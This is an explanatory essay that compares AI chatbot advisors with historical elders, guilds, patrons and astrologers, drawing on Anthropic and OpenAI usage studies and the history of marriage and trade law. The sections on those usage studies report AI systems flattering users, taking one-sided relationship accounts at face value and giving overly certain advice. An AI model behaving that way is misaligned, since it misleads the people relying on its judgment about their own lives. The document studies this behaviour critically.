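# Handing major life decisions to AI advisors, compared with elders, guilds and patrons

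## What people ask AI advisors to decide and how the systems answer

An AI advisor is an AI system, usually a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that a person asks what to do in their own life. For most of history people took such questions to other people, who in many societies made the decision for them. Parents and elders arranged marriages. Guilds, the associations of masters that controlled a town's trades, decided who could enter them, and patrons found posts for the clients who served them. Comparing AI advisors with these older ones mainly means examining how much of a decision each takes over and what happens to the person who hands it over.

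The questions are ordinary. A nurse with a steady job might ask whether to take a better-paid one at a clinic in another city. A woman might ask whether to accept a proposal from a man who does not want children. A couple with some savings and a credit-card debt might ask whether to invest the money or clear the debt. They all need facts that a search engine can supply, such as rents in the new city or the interest rate on the card. But they are also asking what to do, and that makes the chatbot an advisor. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists life advice and coaching among the things people had come to use ChatGPT for, along with search, coding and writing.

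Automated investment services and matchmaking apps also deal with money and marriage, but they work differently from chatbots. An automated investment service asks a client a fixed set of questions about goals and risk, then follows set rules to put the client's money into a portfolio. A matchmaking app proposes partners from among its own members, whereas a chatbot has no members and works on whatever the user brings to it. The Journal reported in June 2026 that some daters use AI matchmaking services, but that daters more commonly have a chatbot draft messages to possible partners and interpret the replies. This is an example of oracle use, which means asking an AI system to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or wording on a personal question, rather than to help the user work it out.

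### How a chatbot comes to give advice

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the preceding text. The training text includes a great deal of advice from newspaper columns, forum threads and personal finance guides, so the model can follow a description of a quarrel with the kind of reply people write. This first stage of training does not favour good advice over common advice.

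Developers then train the model on human ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a second model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which one a rater would choose. Usually, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This gives an even chance when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. Further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. The scores reflect what raters liked when they read the answers, not how the decisions turned out, such as how a nurse is doing a year after moving to a new city. If raters lean even slightly towards answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement.

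*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information.

Developers also write down how the system should behave and train it towards that text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and the company uses it directly in training. In August 2025 OpenAI announced a rule for a question close to the marriage one above. When someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. The rule is meant to prevent oracle use, but the system's behaviour also depends on what the ratings have already rewarded.

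The model answers from the text of the conversation and whatever the developer adds to it. ChatGPT, for instance, has memory summaries that carry information about a user from one chat to another, so an answer about a job offer could draw on an earlier mention of a sick parent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes these summaries as a source of context about a person even after OpenAI has removed the username. But the information in them still comes from the user, so the chatbot usually has only the user's account of a partner, employer or family, and no way to ask them for theirs.

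### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

The fullest public evidence on these conversations comes from Anthropic's study of its own users, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published on 30 April 2026. Researchers drew a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April and filtered it for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out 37,657 conversations, about 6% of the filtered set, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. It excluded requests for facts or general opinions.

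Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, professional and career questions for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality made up most of the rest. Each conversation counted only under its most prominent topic. Some questions were high-stakes, including those about immigration routes, infant care, doses of medicine and credit-card debt. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. In 22% of cases, people mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is presumably higher, since people did not have to mention it.

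The researchers focused on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Their examples include telling someone, based on a one-sided account, that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, and telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call." A second classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It marked 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

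Conversations about relationships make up 12% of all guidance conversations but a third of the sycophantic ones. A quarter of them are sycophantic, compared with roughly 7% of guidance conversations on other topics.

Anthropic attributes the gap partly to pushback. Users disputed Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains, and sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. (These rates imply an overall figure nearer 10% than 9%, a small mismatch that Anthropic does not explain.) But more frequent pushback cannot explain much of the gap, which is about eighteen percentage points. Six more disputed conversations in every hundred, each twice as likely to show sycophancy, would add only about half a point. Either pushback has a much stronger effect when the subject is a relationship, or there is another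 cause. The obvious candidate, which Anthropic also cites, is that Claude hears only the user's side of the story. Claude often agreed outright that the absent party was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness.

The company then tried to train the behaviour away. Researchers collected ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. To test the resulting models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers gave them the opening part of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as though they had written the earlier replies themselves. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent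 with what it has already written. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved across the other domains.

In one example, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, reversed its view when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

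It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new training. Many things change between models, and Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship scenarios for comparison. The test conversations also came from users who had pressed a feedback button, so the result shows improvement on selected bad cases but does not measure the new rate in everyday use.

All the sycophancy rates depend on grading by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which staff checked by hand on a small subset of conversations that users had agreed to share. A grader from the same family as the model it grades may make the same mistakes. If Claude takes a one-sided story at face value when advising, it may do so again when grading the advice. Anthropic had related problems when it let outside researchers ask questions about its usage data. It reported in August 2026 that results are sensitive to the wording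 of a question, and that errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a question that forces the model to name a problem in every conversation will overstate how often problems occur. Staff removed one question from the results of a University of Oxford team because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading categories.

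That fault probably did not affect the sycophancy figures, since the classifier could label a conversation as not sycophantic and usually did. The difference between domains is also likely to be more reliable than the rates themselves, because a grader that is too strict everywhere would raise both the 9% and the 25%. The 38% for spirituality deserves more caution, because the grader has to judge what counts as too much agreement when the facts are in dispute. Transcripts end when the user closes the chat, so they cannot show whether anyone followed the advice, though a UK AI Security Institute study that Anthropic cites found that people very often do.

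### OpenAI's internal figure

On 29 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported a higher figure for ChatGPT, where about 15% of conversations are requests for life advice, according to an internal document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper. Nearly half of those requests concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story, which Kashmir Hill wrote. OpenAI has not published the figure, so outsiders cannot examine the definition or the sample behind it.

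Hill's main subject is a Manhattan hedge-fund worker in his late twenties who has run much of his dating life through ChatGPT and Claude for months. He has the chatbots polish his dating profile and interpret messages from the women he meets, and he uploads transcripts of his dates to Claude for analysis. A couple in their forties instead use ChatGPT to mediate when an argument gets heated because it slows the conversation down, and both partners can tell it their side.

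OpenAI's model behaviour team had reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and found that it could escalate a user's emotions, leap into analysis before gathering enough context, and sound certain about things nobody can know, such as whether a former partner would come to love the user again. The August 2025 rule called for ChatGPT to ask questions first and give no verdict, so on this evidence ChatGPT still fell short of the rule in some conversations. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that overly categorical advice can inflame tensions. OpenAI told the *Times* that it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT handle difficult relationship questions.

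### Why the percentages differ

Other published figures range from under 2% to more than half. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a large study of consumer use released in September 2025, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would still be more than 47 million. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that practical advice ranked first in newer OpenAI data, at 28.1% of requests.

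| Source | Product | What counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations University | ChatGPT | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude | Asking what one should do in one's personal life | Conversations, filtered for unique users | About 6% |
| Faisal | ChatGPT | Life advice | Conversations | About 15% |
| Rijo | ChatGPT | Practical advice | Requests | 28.1% |
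| Stanford team, in Anthropic | Claude | Delegating a consequential task | Conversations | Over half |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. "Practical guidance" in the 2025 study included help with schoolwork and workout tips, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Anthropic's definition is much narrower and excludes general questions, even on intimate subjects. An earlier Anthropic study used another category, "affective" conversations, which covered interpersonal advice and coaching but also companionship and romantic roleplay. A question about paying off credit-card debt would count in the guidance study but normally not in the affective one.

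Whether a figure counts chats or messages matters as much. Suppose one chat in ten is about a break-up and has four messages, while the other nine average twenty messages each. Break-ups then make up 10% of chats but about 2% of messages. The 2025 figure of 1.9% of messages and the internal document's figure, which implies that about 7% of chats concern interpersonal problems, therefore do not show that the share of such questions more than tripled. Some growth is still plausible, because Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work-related share of consumer ChatGPT messages fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025.

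The sources also cover different users. Anthropic warns that Claude users are not a representative sample of the population, and it filters for unique users so that a person who asks for guidance every day counts no more than one who asks once. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves. The figures that come closest to measuring how often people ask a chatbot what to do in their own lives are Anthropic's and the one in the *Times*, which range from one conversation in seventeen to one in seven.

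The Stanford figure in the table is broader in scope. Researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and counted a task as consequential if it affected other people or was hard to undo. Much of that is ordinary work, although people were most likely to bring consequential tasks when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. In nearly three-quarters of all conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word.

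## How elders, guilds and patrons decided for individuals

Parents, guilds and patrons all took part in delegated choice, in which someone other than the person affected makes or largely settles a decision. Refusing them usually had more serious consequences than ignoring a chatbot's advice, because parents controlled property, guilds controlled the right to practise a trade, and patrons controlled access to posts. How much say the person kept varied with the place, the period and the family's wealth.

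### Elders and the choice of a spouse

In an arranged marriage, the family or a matchmaker chooses or proposes the partners, and the couple consent. Without their consent, it is a forced marriage. *The Decline of Arranged Marriage?* (Allendorf and Pandian, 2016) describes the customary Indian form, in which parents choose a spouse based on caste or ethnicity, religion and the other family's standing. The couple have little or no contact before the wedding.

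Parents often relied on a go-between. Padmanabhan, a factory manager from a Tamil family, has been married for 35 years through such a match and describes the go-between admiringly in *The Oldest Algorithm* (Padmanabhan, 2026). She was an older woman who had known both families since before the children were born. She judged a family's finances by how it had coped when the father retired early, and a girl's temper by how she behaved at weddings where things went wrong. She could tell whether a mother's worry about a horoscope was sincere or a bargaining move.

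The main evidence is one happy marriage, and Padmanabhan concedes that the system carried patriarchal assumptions. Still, the go-between heard from both sides and had watched them for years, which a chatbot normally hasn't. She knew only her own circle of acquaintances, and the system came under strain as families scattered across countries. Matrimonial websites then offered searches by height, salary and caste. A young doctor in Padmanabhan's family spent four months on one, with help from paid counsellors, before giving up.

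Families enforced their choices mostly through property. Parents who disliked a match could withhold the dowry, the property a bride's family sent with her. Where the groom's family paid bridewealth to the bride's, a young man without cattle or cash of his own needed his father's help to pay it. In many societies the bride's family had to return some of the bridewealth if she left her husband, which gave her parents a reason to send her back. Inheritance gave parents control for the longest, since a son who expected the farm might wait decades for it. Parents with little to leave had less control. In north-western Europe many young people left home in their teens to work as servants and often married in their mid-twenties on their own savings.

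Some parents used force. The Pastons were a landowning family in Norfolk whose letters survive from the fifteenth century. Around 1449, during talks about marrying Elizabeth Paston to a disfigured widower of about fifty, her mother kept her away from visitors and beat her once or twice a week, according to a cousin's letter. The match fell through, and Elizabeth married another man several years later.

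### The church's rule on consent

By Elizabeth's time, the law of the western church had for almost three centuries required only the couple's consent to a marriage. Roman law had also required the consent of the father of either one who was still in his legal power. Almost everyone with a living father was in his power, according to the lecture notes in the Ames Foundation's *Class Outline*.

Two twelfth-century theories of marriage replaced the father's decision with the couple's own acts. Gratian, who compiled the church's standard legal textbook around 1140, held that a couple began a marriage by betrothal and completed it by intercourse, and that it could be dissolved until then. Peter Lombard, a theologian in Paris, held that words of present consent ("I take you as my wife") made an indissoluble marriage at once, with or without intercourse, but that a promise to marry in the future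 could still be dissolved.

Pope Alexander III (1159–1181) changed position several times on what made a marriage before combining consent and consummation. Present consent made a marriage immediately, and a freely given promise to marry in the future became an indissoluble marriage if the couple then slept together. The University of Oregon's *Canon Law on Marriage* points out that this emphasis left little room for parental approval or a public ceremony.

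It is unclear whether the church meant to free young people from their elders. The historian Charles Donahue argued in 1972 that Alexander consistently aimed to undermine the control of lords and fathers over marriage, an argument that *The Effect of Alexander III's 'Rules on the Formation of Marriage'* (2023) calls "splendid but controversial". One of Alexander's early rulings, from the 1160s, fits this argument poorly. A man identified only as B. had slept with Guilla, who was betrothed to someone else, and the officials of Pisa used threats to make him marry her. Alexander told the clergy of Lucca to release B. if they could establish the earlier betrothal, and otherwise to compel him to keep her as his wife. The threats do not seem to have decided the matter, though church lawyers later came to treat serious force or fear as a ground for annulling a marriage.

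Under the settled rule, a couple could marry in a garden with nobody watching, and their parents could disinherit them but could not undo the marriage. The rule also made marriages hard to prove, which left the more vulnerable partner exposed if the other one lied. In a church court case from 1271, which the Ames Foundation also reproduces, a woman named Alice brought three witnesses to show that William had married her. William admitted sleeping with her but denied any marriage.

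### The struggle over parental consent

The Council of Trent, a reforming council of the Catholic church, ruled on secret marriages in 1563. In its decree, translated in the Ames Foundation's *Sample Statutes and Homologations*, the bishops complained of men who left a wife they had married in secret and publicly married another. They condemned anyone who claimed that children's marriages were invalid without parental consent, and acted against secrecy instead. The parish priest now had to announce a coming marriage in church on three festival days, ask both partners for their consent and marry them before two or three witnesses. A marriage without the priest and witnesses was void.

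The announcements, known as banns, gave parents warning and time to argue, but no veto. The council foresaw that relatives might use the delay to prevent a marriage. If there was good reason to suspect malicious obstruction, the priest could cut the announcements to one, or hold the wedding first and make them afterwards.

The French crown wanted parents to be able to veto their children's marriages, and the French refused to publish Trent's decree. Henri II had already issued an edict in February 1557 (1556 in the old calendar) that let parents throughout France disinherit children who married without their consent. In 1579 the Ordinance of Blois forbade priests to marry anyone still under parental authority without evidence of the parents' consent. Enticing a person under 25 into marriage without that consent counted in law as a kind of abduction, and the ordinance made it punishable by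 death even if the young person swore to having agreed.

Louis XIII went further in 1639 and disinherited couples under 25 who broke the rules, along with their children. In the declaration's preamble, he argued that children's reverence for their parents underpins subjects' obedience to their king, and complained that parents kept forgiving their children. The new law applied the penalties for abduction even when parents consented afterwards, so the elders no longer had the last word either. Sons over 30 and daughters over 25 had to ask for their parents' advice in writing or risk disinheritance, but they did not have to follow it.

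England kept the medieval rule until 1754, when *An Act for the Better Preventing of Clandestine Marriage* took effect. Parliament had passed the law, usually called Hardwicke's Act, the year before. Its declared target, according to *The Marriage Act of 1753* (Rogers, 2023), was the penniless adventurer who ran off with a young heiress, but it also brought the form of weddings under much wider secular control.

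Under the Act, people under 21 could marry by banns unless a parent or guardian openly objected in church while the priest was reading them, which made the banns void. To marry by licence, which avoided the public announcements, they needed their father's consent, or the marriage was void. If the father was dead, the right to consent passed to a guardian, and then to the mother if she had not remarried. Licences appealed to people who could pay for privacy, so this stricter rule applied mainly to families with property.

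A couple could petition the Lord Chancellor if a guardian or mother was insane, abroad or unreasonably withholding consent, but they had no such appeal against a father. Parliament also stopped the church courts from enforcing promises of marriage, so a jilted woman could no longer use them to make a man marry her.

The Act did not apply in Scotland, and couples who could afford the journey soon began eloping to Gretna Green, just over the border. This gave them an exit, meaning a way to leave an advisor or arrangement without too much hardship. In 1823 Parliament stopped making minors' marriages void for lack of parental consent. Nobody under 18 has been able to marry in England and Wales since February 2023, so parental consent no longer has any legal role there.

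### Joint choice in India

In some countries, elders have almost stopped choosing spouses. Allendorf and Pandian cite Japan, where 60% of women who married in the late 1950s had an arranged marriage and almost none did by the early 2000s. In India, they found that parents still had a say in most marriages, based on a national survey of 46,010 women who first married between 1970 and 2012. Parents alone chose the husband in half of the marriages from the 1970s and a third of those from the 2000s. The share of women who chose jointly with their parents rose from 47% to two-thirds, and the share who chose entirely by themselves rose from 3% to 6%.

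The regions differ sharply. In the north, parents alone made 72% of the choices in the 1970s and still made about half in the 2000s. In the south, more than 80% of choices were already joint in the 1970s. The north-east was the only region where many women chose alone, and 34% did so by the 2000s.

But "joint" covers a wide range. Interviewers asked each woman who had chosen her husband. If she said her parents had, they asked whether she had had any say, and the researchers counted a yes as a joint choice. Joint choices therefore include both a woman who went through a dozen candidates with her mother and one who could only refuse the man her parents proposed. Some of the growth in joint choice may only mean that more daughters could refuse a match.

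Figures on how well the couples knew each other support the same conclusion. Among women who chose jointly, 58% first met their husband on the wedding day, compared with 88% of those whose parents chose alone. More than a third of the women who said they had chosen by themselves also first met their husband that day, which raises doubts about the survey question. Some may have understood "knowing" a man to mean more than having met him. The survey also left out men, who probably have more say than women, so it likely understates choice across both sexes.

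Parents' preferences persisted after they lost sole control over the choice of spouse. Even among marriages that women arranged alone, only 17% crossed caste lines, compared with fewer than 5% of those in which parents took part. These data don't show whether arranged marriages turn out better or worse than others.

### Coverture

In England the choice of a husband also settled who would make most of a woman's financial decisions. Under coverture, the common-law doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity with her husband's, her money, wages and movable goods became his, including the stock of any shop she owned. He collected the rents from her land but could not permanently sell it without her agreement. She usually could not make contracts or sue in her own name. A single woman or a widow could do both, and she controlled her own property.

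Rich families could protect a wife's property from her husband by having lawyers place it with trustees for her "separate use" before the wedding. The Court of Chancery enforced the trust against the husband. This protection depended on a father or guardian who could pay for it and thought to negotiate it. Leaving a marriage was nearly impossible, because until 1857 a full divorce required a private Act of Parliament, and only a few hundred people ever obtained one.

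Parliament removed the property rules in two main steps. The Married Women's Property Act of 1870 let a wife keep her own earnings, savings from them, and some inheritances, including sums of up to £200. The 1882 Act, in force from January 1883, let women who married from then on keep everything they owned or later acquired. Women already married gained control of whatever came to them after that date. A wife could also make contracts concerning her property and go to court without her husband. Coverture had gone further than most parental control, because a woman who consented to marry also handed over a lifetime of later decisions.

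### Guilds and entry to a trade

Parents often chose their son's trade too. A father bound the boy to a master by an indenture, a contract that a clerk wrote out twice on one sheet and cut apart along a wavy line, so that matching the halves would prove they were genuine. The master promised training, food and lodging. In return, the boy promised to work for him (in England, usually for seven years), keep his secrets, stay away from taverns and gambling, and not marry. During those years, the master therefore also controlled much of the boy's life outside work. Families often paid the master a premium, which ranged from a few pounds in a humble craft to hundreds in the leading merchant houses.

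A boy's family chose his trade, and the guild decided whether he could practise it. A boy who completed his apprenticeship became a journeyman, working for wages, and might later become a master with his own shop. In much of continental Europe, he had to submit a masterpiece for established masters to examine, and many German guilds first required several years of travel. In London, a former apprentice took up the "freedom" of his company and of the city for a fee. Members' sons could claim this freedom by birth, and others could buy it. Elsewhere too, masters' sons often paid less or skipped some requirements.

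The masters who made these decisions knew the trade well enough to judge the quality of the work. But they were also admitting future competitors, and they imposed requirements unrelated to skill. Many German guilds demanded proof of legitimate birth. Guilds across Europe excluded Jews and kept most women from becoming masters, although a master's widow could often keep running his shop. Guild officers searched workshops, seized goods and fined people who worked without permission.

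The English Parliament extended part of this system to the whole country in the Statute of Artificers of 1563. Nobody could lawfully take up a craft then in use in England without first serving a seven-year apprenticeship. The fine was forty shillings for each month of illegal work. In towns, the term could not end before the apprentice turned 24. Some of the better trades were open only to children whose parents had a certain amount of property.

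Judges read the statute narrowly and exempted trades that had not existed in 1563. Adam Smith ridiculed the results in *The Wealth of Nations*. A wheelwright could make coaches because coachmaking was a new trade, but a coachmaker could not make his own wheels because wheelmaking was an old one.

Under the statute, magistrates could release an apprentice from a master who mistreated him. Many apprentices left before their term ended, and a craftsman without guild membership could move to a village or suburb outside the guild's reach. The 1563 requirement still applied there in principle, but it was enforced only if someone brought a prosecution.

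Governments eventually abolished the guilds' powers. The French minister Turgot did so in 1776, but the crown restored the guilds within months, and the revolutionary assembly abolished them for good in 1791. Prussia opened its trades in 1810 and 1811. The British Parliament repealed the apprenticeship requirement in 1814, and in 1835 it ended the exclusive trading rights that survived in most English boroughs. After these changes, a young person entering one of these trades still needed training and customers but no longer needed permission from the people already in it.

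### Patrons and the posts they could give

A patron, by contrast, could rarely forbid anything. He offered protection, posts or money, and his client owed him loyalty and service. In ancient Rome, clients called at their patron's house in the morning and supported him in public, and he gave them small gifts, help in court and introductions. Freed slaves became clients of their former owners by law, while other people became clients more or less by choice.

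The letters of Pliny the Younger, a Roman senator, show how a patron found a post for a client. Around the year 100, Pliny obtained a junior officer's post for the writer Suetonius by asking a friend who was about to govern Britain. Suetonius did not want the post and asked Pliny to transfer it to a relative, and Pliny agreed. A client on good terms with his patron could evidently decline a career without losing the friendship, and even have the post given to someone else.

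Placement still worked in much the same way in early modern Europe. In the English church, many landowners had the right to nominate a parish priest, whom the bishop then admitted. An abstract in Project Gutenberg's *The Paston Letters* records William Paston's complaint in October 1478 that his mother had nominated a clerk to the church of Oxnead within the legal time limit, but the bishop's deputy had not admitted him. While the clerk could do little but wait, William asked a contact to press the bishop and added that the post was worth very little.

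Powerful men arranged marriages too. According to a note in the Project Gutenberg edition, Lord Grey proposed a husband for Elizabeth Paston in 1454, five years after her mother beat her.

Patrons chose partly on what they knew of a client and partly to please other people. Ferraro, on the Clergy Database website, cites letters between the prime minister William Pitt and Bishop Pretyman. In 1797 the bishop wanted to find a suitable post for Philip Douglas, the master of a Cambridge college, simply because "the University would be pleased". Army officers bought most infantry and cavalry commissions until 1871, but they also needed their superiors' approval, so connections counted as well as money.

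A client who fell out with a patron needed another source of support, which Samuel Johnson found in the book trade. In 1747 he addressed the plan of his English dictionary to Lord Chesterfield, a politician and leader of taste, who gave him £10 and then ignored him. When the dictionary was nearly finished, Chesterfield praised it in a magazine. In a letter to him in February 1755, Johnson compared a patron to someone who watches without concern as a man struggles in the water and offers help once he has reached land.

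In his dictionary, Samuel Johnson defined a patron as "commonly a wretch who supports with insolence, and is paid with flattery". He could risk the insult because booksellers had contracted to pay him 1,500 guineas for the work. AI advisors tend to reverse the direction of flattery by flattering the people they advise.

Competitive examinations replaced much of the patronage in government work. Britain introduced them for most of its civil service in 1870 and abolished the purchase of army commissions the following year. Recommendations still mattered, but patrons controlled fewer posts.

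### The astrologers' consulting rooms

People also took these questions to advisors who had no power over them. The best documented are Simon Forman, an astrologer in Elizabethan London, and Richard Napier, a Buckinghamshire clergyman whom Forman taught. They and their assistants kept notes on roughly 80,000 consultations between 1596 and 1634, according to *What are the casebooks?*, from The Casebooks of Simon Forman and Richard Napier, a University of Cambridge digital edition. At least 90% of the questions were about health, which leaves at most about 8,000 on everything else, including marriage, careers, lawsuits and stolen goods. Health was also the most common topic in Anthropic's study of personal guidance, but its share was far smaller.

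The non-medical questions are similar to those people now ask chatbots. *What questions did they ask?*, from The Casebooks of Simon Forman and Richard Napier, includes categories for whether to marry a particular person, which of several suitors to choose, and whether to change jobs, move house, or buy or sell property. In January 1617, a kinswoman of Napier's cousin asked whether it would be good to marry a Londoner (Kassell, Hawkins and colleagues, *CASE25964*). In 1631, another client asked whether it would be advantageous and fitting to serve a certain great lord (Kassell and colleagues, *CASE72799*).

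*What did the astrologers record?*, by Kassell, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the routine of a consultation. The astrologer wrote down the client's name and age, the question and the exact time. He then drew a chart of the planets at that moment, since this branch of astrology works from the time of the question, not the time of birth. He usually added a judgment based on the chart and whatever else he had seen or heard. Some clients paid in money and some in goods.

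The judgments could be very definite. In July 1614 Samuel Harrison asked whether a friend would marry, when, and whether the marriage would be a burden or a blessing. Napier answered that the friend would marry in three or four years and have "an honest loving" wife with whom he would do well (*CASE23741*, also edited by Kassell and colleagues). OpenAI's reviewers found the same kind of certainty in ChatGPT.

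Clients did not have to believe all this. Kassell (2014), in *Casebooks in Early Modern England*, argues that the astrologer had to establish his authority during the meeting and negotiate a judgment with the client. Earlier historians, including Keith Thomas and Michael MacDonald, explained the demand for astrology by the comfort it gave people in anxious lives. Kassell thinks this reduces the meeting to a neat transaction between two calculating people. Both views can be true, since a client who doubted astrology could still find relief in a firm answer. But Kassell's argument is mainly about illness, where clients could compare the diagnosis with their own symptoms. A woman asking about an unfamiliar suitor had less information to use in negotiating the judgment.

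Clients could easily leave an astrologer. Forman practised without a licence and competed with surgeons, apothecaries and physicians for patients who "liked to shop around", as the University of Cambridge puts it in *From the casebooks of the most notorious astrologer doctors in all England*. Of just under 46,000 patients in The Casebooks of Simon Forman and Richard Napier, just over 71% appear only once. Many of Forman's records are lost, which hides some repeat visits, but most clients still do not seem to have relied on Napier to direct their lives.

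An advisor without power could still serve people who had it. Parents asked about their children, and masters asked about their servants. In 1602 a Mr Leate asked whether Toby would be a good servant if he took him back. The entry, *CASE17492* in the edition by Kassell and colleagues, contains nothing from Toby. Napier also had a place in the patronage system. *CASE42621*, from the same editors, records that in 1615 Raphael Neale wanted Napier to write to a Sir Robert, who might then help Neale enter a duke's service. Napier cast a chart about the request, apparently for his own guidance.

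Consulting someone like Napier is the historical arrangement closest to consulting a chatbot. The client brings the question, the advisor usually hears only one side, and the client is free to ignore the answer. In *History's Great Recommenders*, Schrage describes the oracle at Delphi similarly, with the person who asked responsible for the interpretation they followed. Unlike a chatbot, Napier had a local reputation that villagers could check with neighbours, and he could see the client unless they had sent a messenger.

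| | Elders | Guilds | Patrons | Astrologers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What they decided** | Whom to marry, often which trade | Who could practise a trade | Who received a post or support | Nothing; they gave a judgment |
| **What they knew** | Both families, often through a go-between | The craft, and the candidate's work and origins | The client, or a recommendation | The client's account and a chart |
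| **Cost of refusing** | Lost dowry or inheritance, sometimes violence | Fines, seized goods, no right to trade | Lost favour and future posts | The fee already paid |
| **Way out** | Own wages, elopement, a court in some cases | Release by magistrates, work outside the guild's area | Another patron or a paying public | Ask someone else or ignore the answer |

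## Advice, veto and command: how far a choice is handed over

A father forbidding a marriage and an astrologer advising against it might use the same words, but a daughter could lose her inheritance by defying her father and only the fee by ignoring the astrologer. The six steps in the scale below differ in how much of the choice the other party makes, and in what happens if the person refuses or says nothing.

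| Step | What the other party does | What the person still does | Historical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Supplies facts | Finds the options, weighs them and chooses | A go-between reports how a family coped when the father retired early | A chatbot gives a nurse the rents in another city |
| **Options** | Sets out possible courses | Weighs them and chooses | A mother shows her daughter a dozen possible husbands | A chatbot lists ways for a couple to use their savings |
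| **Recommendation** | Names one course | Decides whether to adopt it, and carries it out | French parents advise a son over 30, who has to ask them but need not obey | A chatbot tells the nurse to take the job |
| **Proposal with veto** | Picks one course and stands ready to carry it out | Accepts or refuses | Pliny obtains an officer's post for Suetonius, who declines it | An AI agent writes a resignation letter and sends it if the user approves |
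| **Decision on request** | Makes the choice because the person asked | Treats the answer as final | Two heirs promise in advance to accept an arbitrator's award | A user asks what to text a date and sends the answer word for word |
| **Command** | Decides unasked and can punish refusal | Obeys or takes the punishment | Guild officers stop an unlicensed craftsman and seize his goods | Software directs an employee's work, and the employer checks that they follow it |

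A recommendation leaves the person to act on it. If a chatbot recommends the job, nothing happens until the nurse writes to the clinic. If an AI agent (a system that can act through other software) has already written the letter, the nurse can send it with one click. A decision on request goes further, because the person agrees to accept the answer before knowing it.

The engineers Sheridan and Verplank distinguished two kinds of veto in their 1978 ten-level scale of automation, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarizes. At one level the computer acts only if a human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human stops it in time. Under Hardwicke's Act, a minor marrying by licence needed a parent's approval, while a minor marrying by banns could go ahead unless a parent objected in time. A parent who was away or hadn't heard about the banns lost the chance to object.

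*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the ten levels for using a single scale, as if more automation always meant less human control. Personal choices don't fit on a single scale either. A mother may do all the searching and screening, then leave her daughter free to choose among the remaining men. In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues suggested looking separately at gathering information, analysing it, choosing and carrying out the choice. The six steps here mainly describe the choosing, so an advisor that only offers options may still have done most of the searching and screening.

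*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from the least autonomous agent to the most: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's ability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action.

People seem to treat advising and acting differently. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the US and UK read replies from three AI advisors to everyday dilemmas, then choose which advisor, if any, to use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message for them to review, and 38% of choices about who should act on their behalf. The rise from 12% to 38% is a fair comparison because the questions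 about consulting and acting used the same six situations, although the drafting tasks used different ones. The choices were hypothetical, so participants didn't face the consequences of an advisor's actions.

### Commands and counsel

In Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes observed that people confuse commands with counsel because "do this" can be either. He distinguished them by the reason behind the words. A commander expects obedience simply because he wills it, while a counsellor argues from the benefit to the listener. This test is difficult to apply to parents, who often gave an order and explained that it was for the child's own good. It is more useful to ask what happens to someone who refuses.

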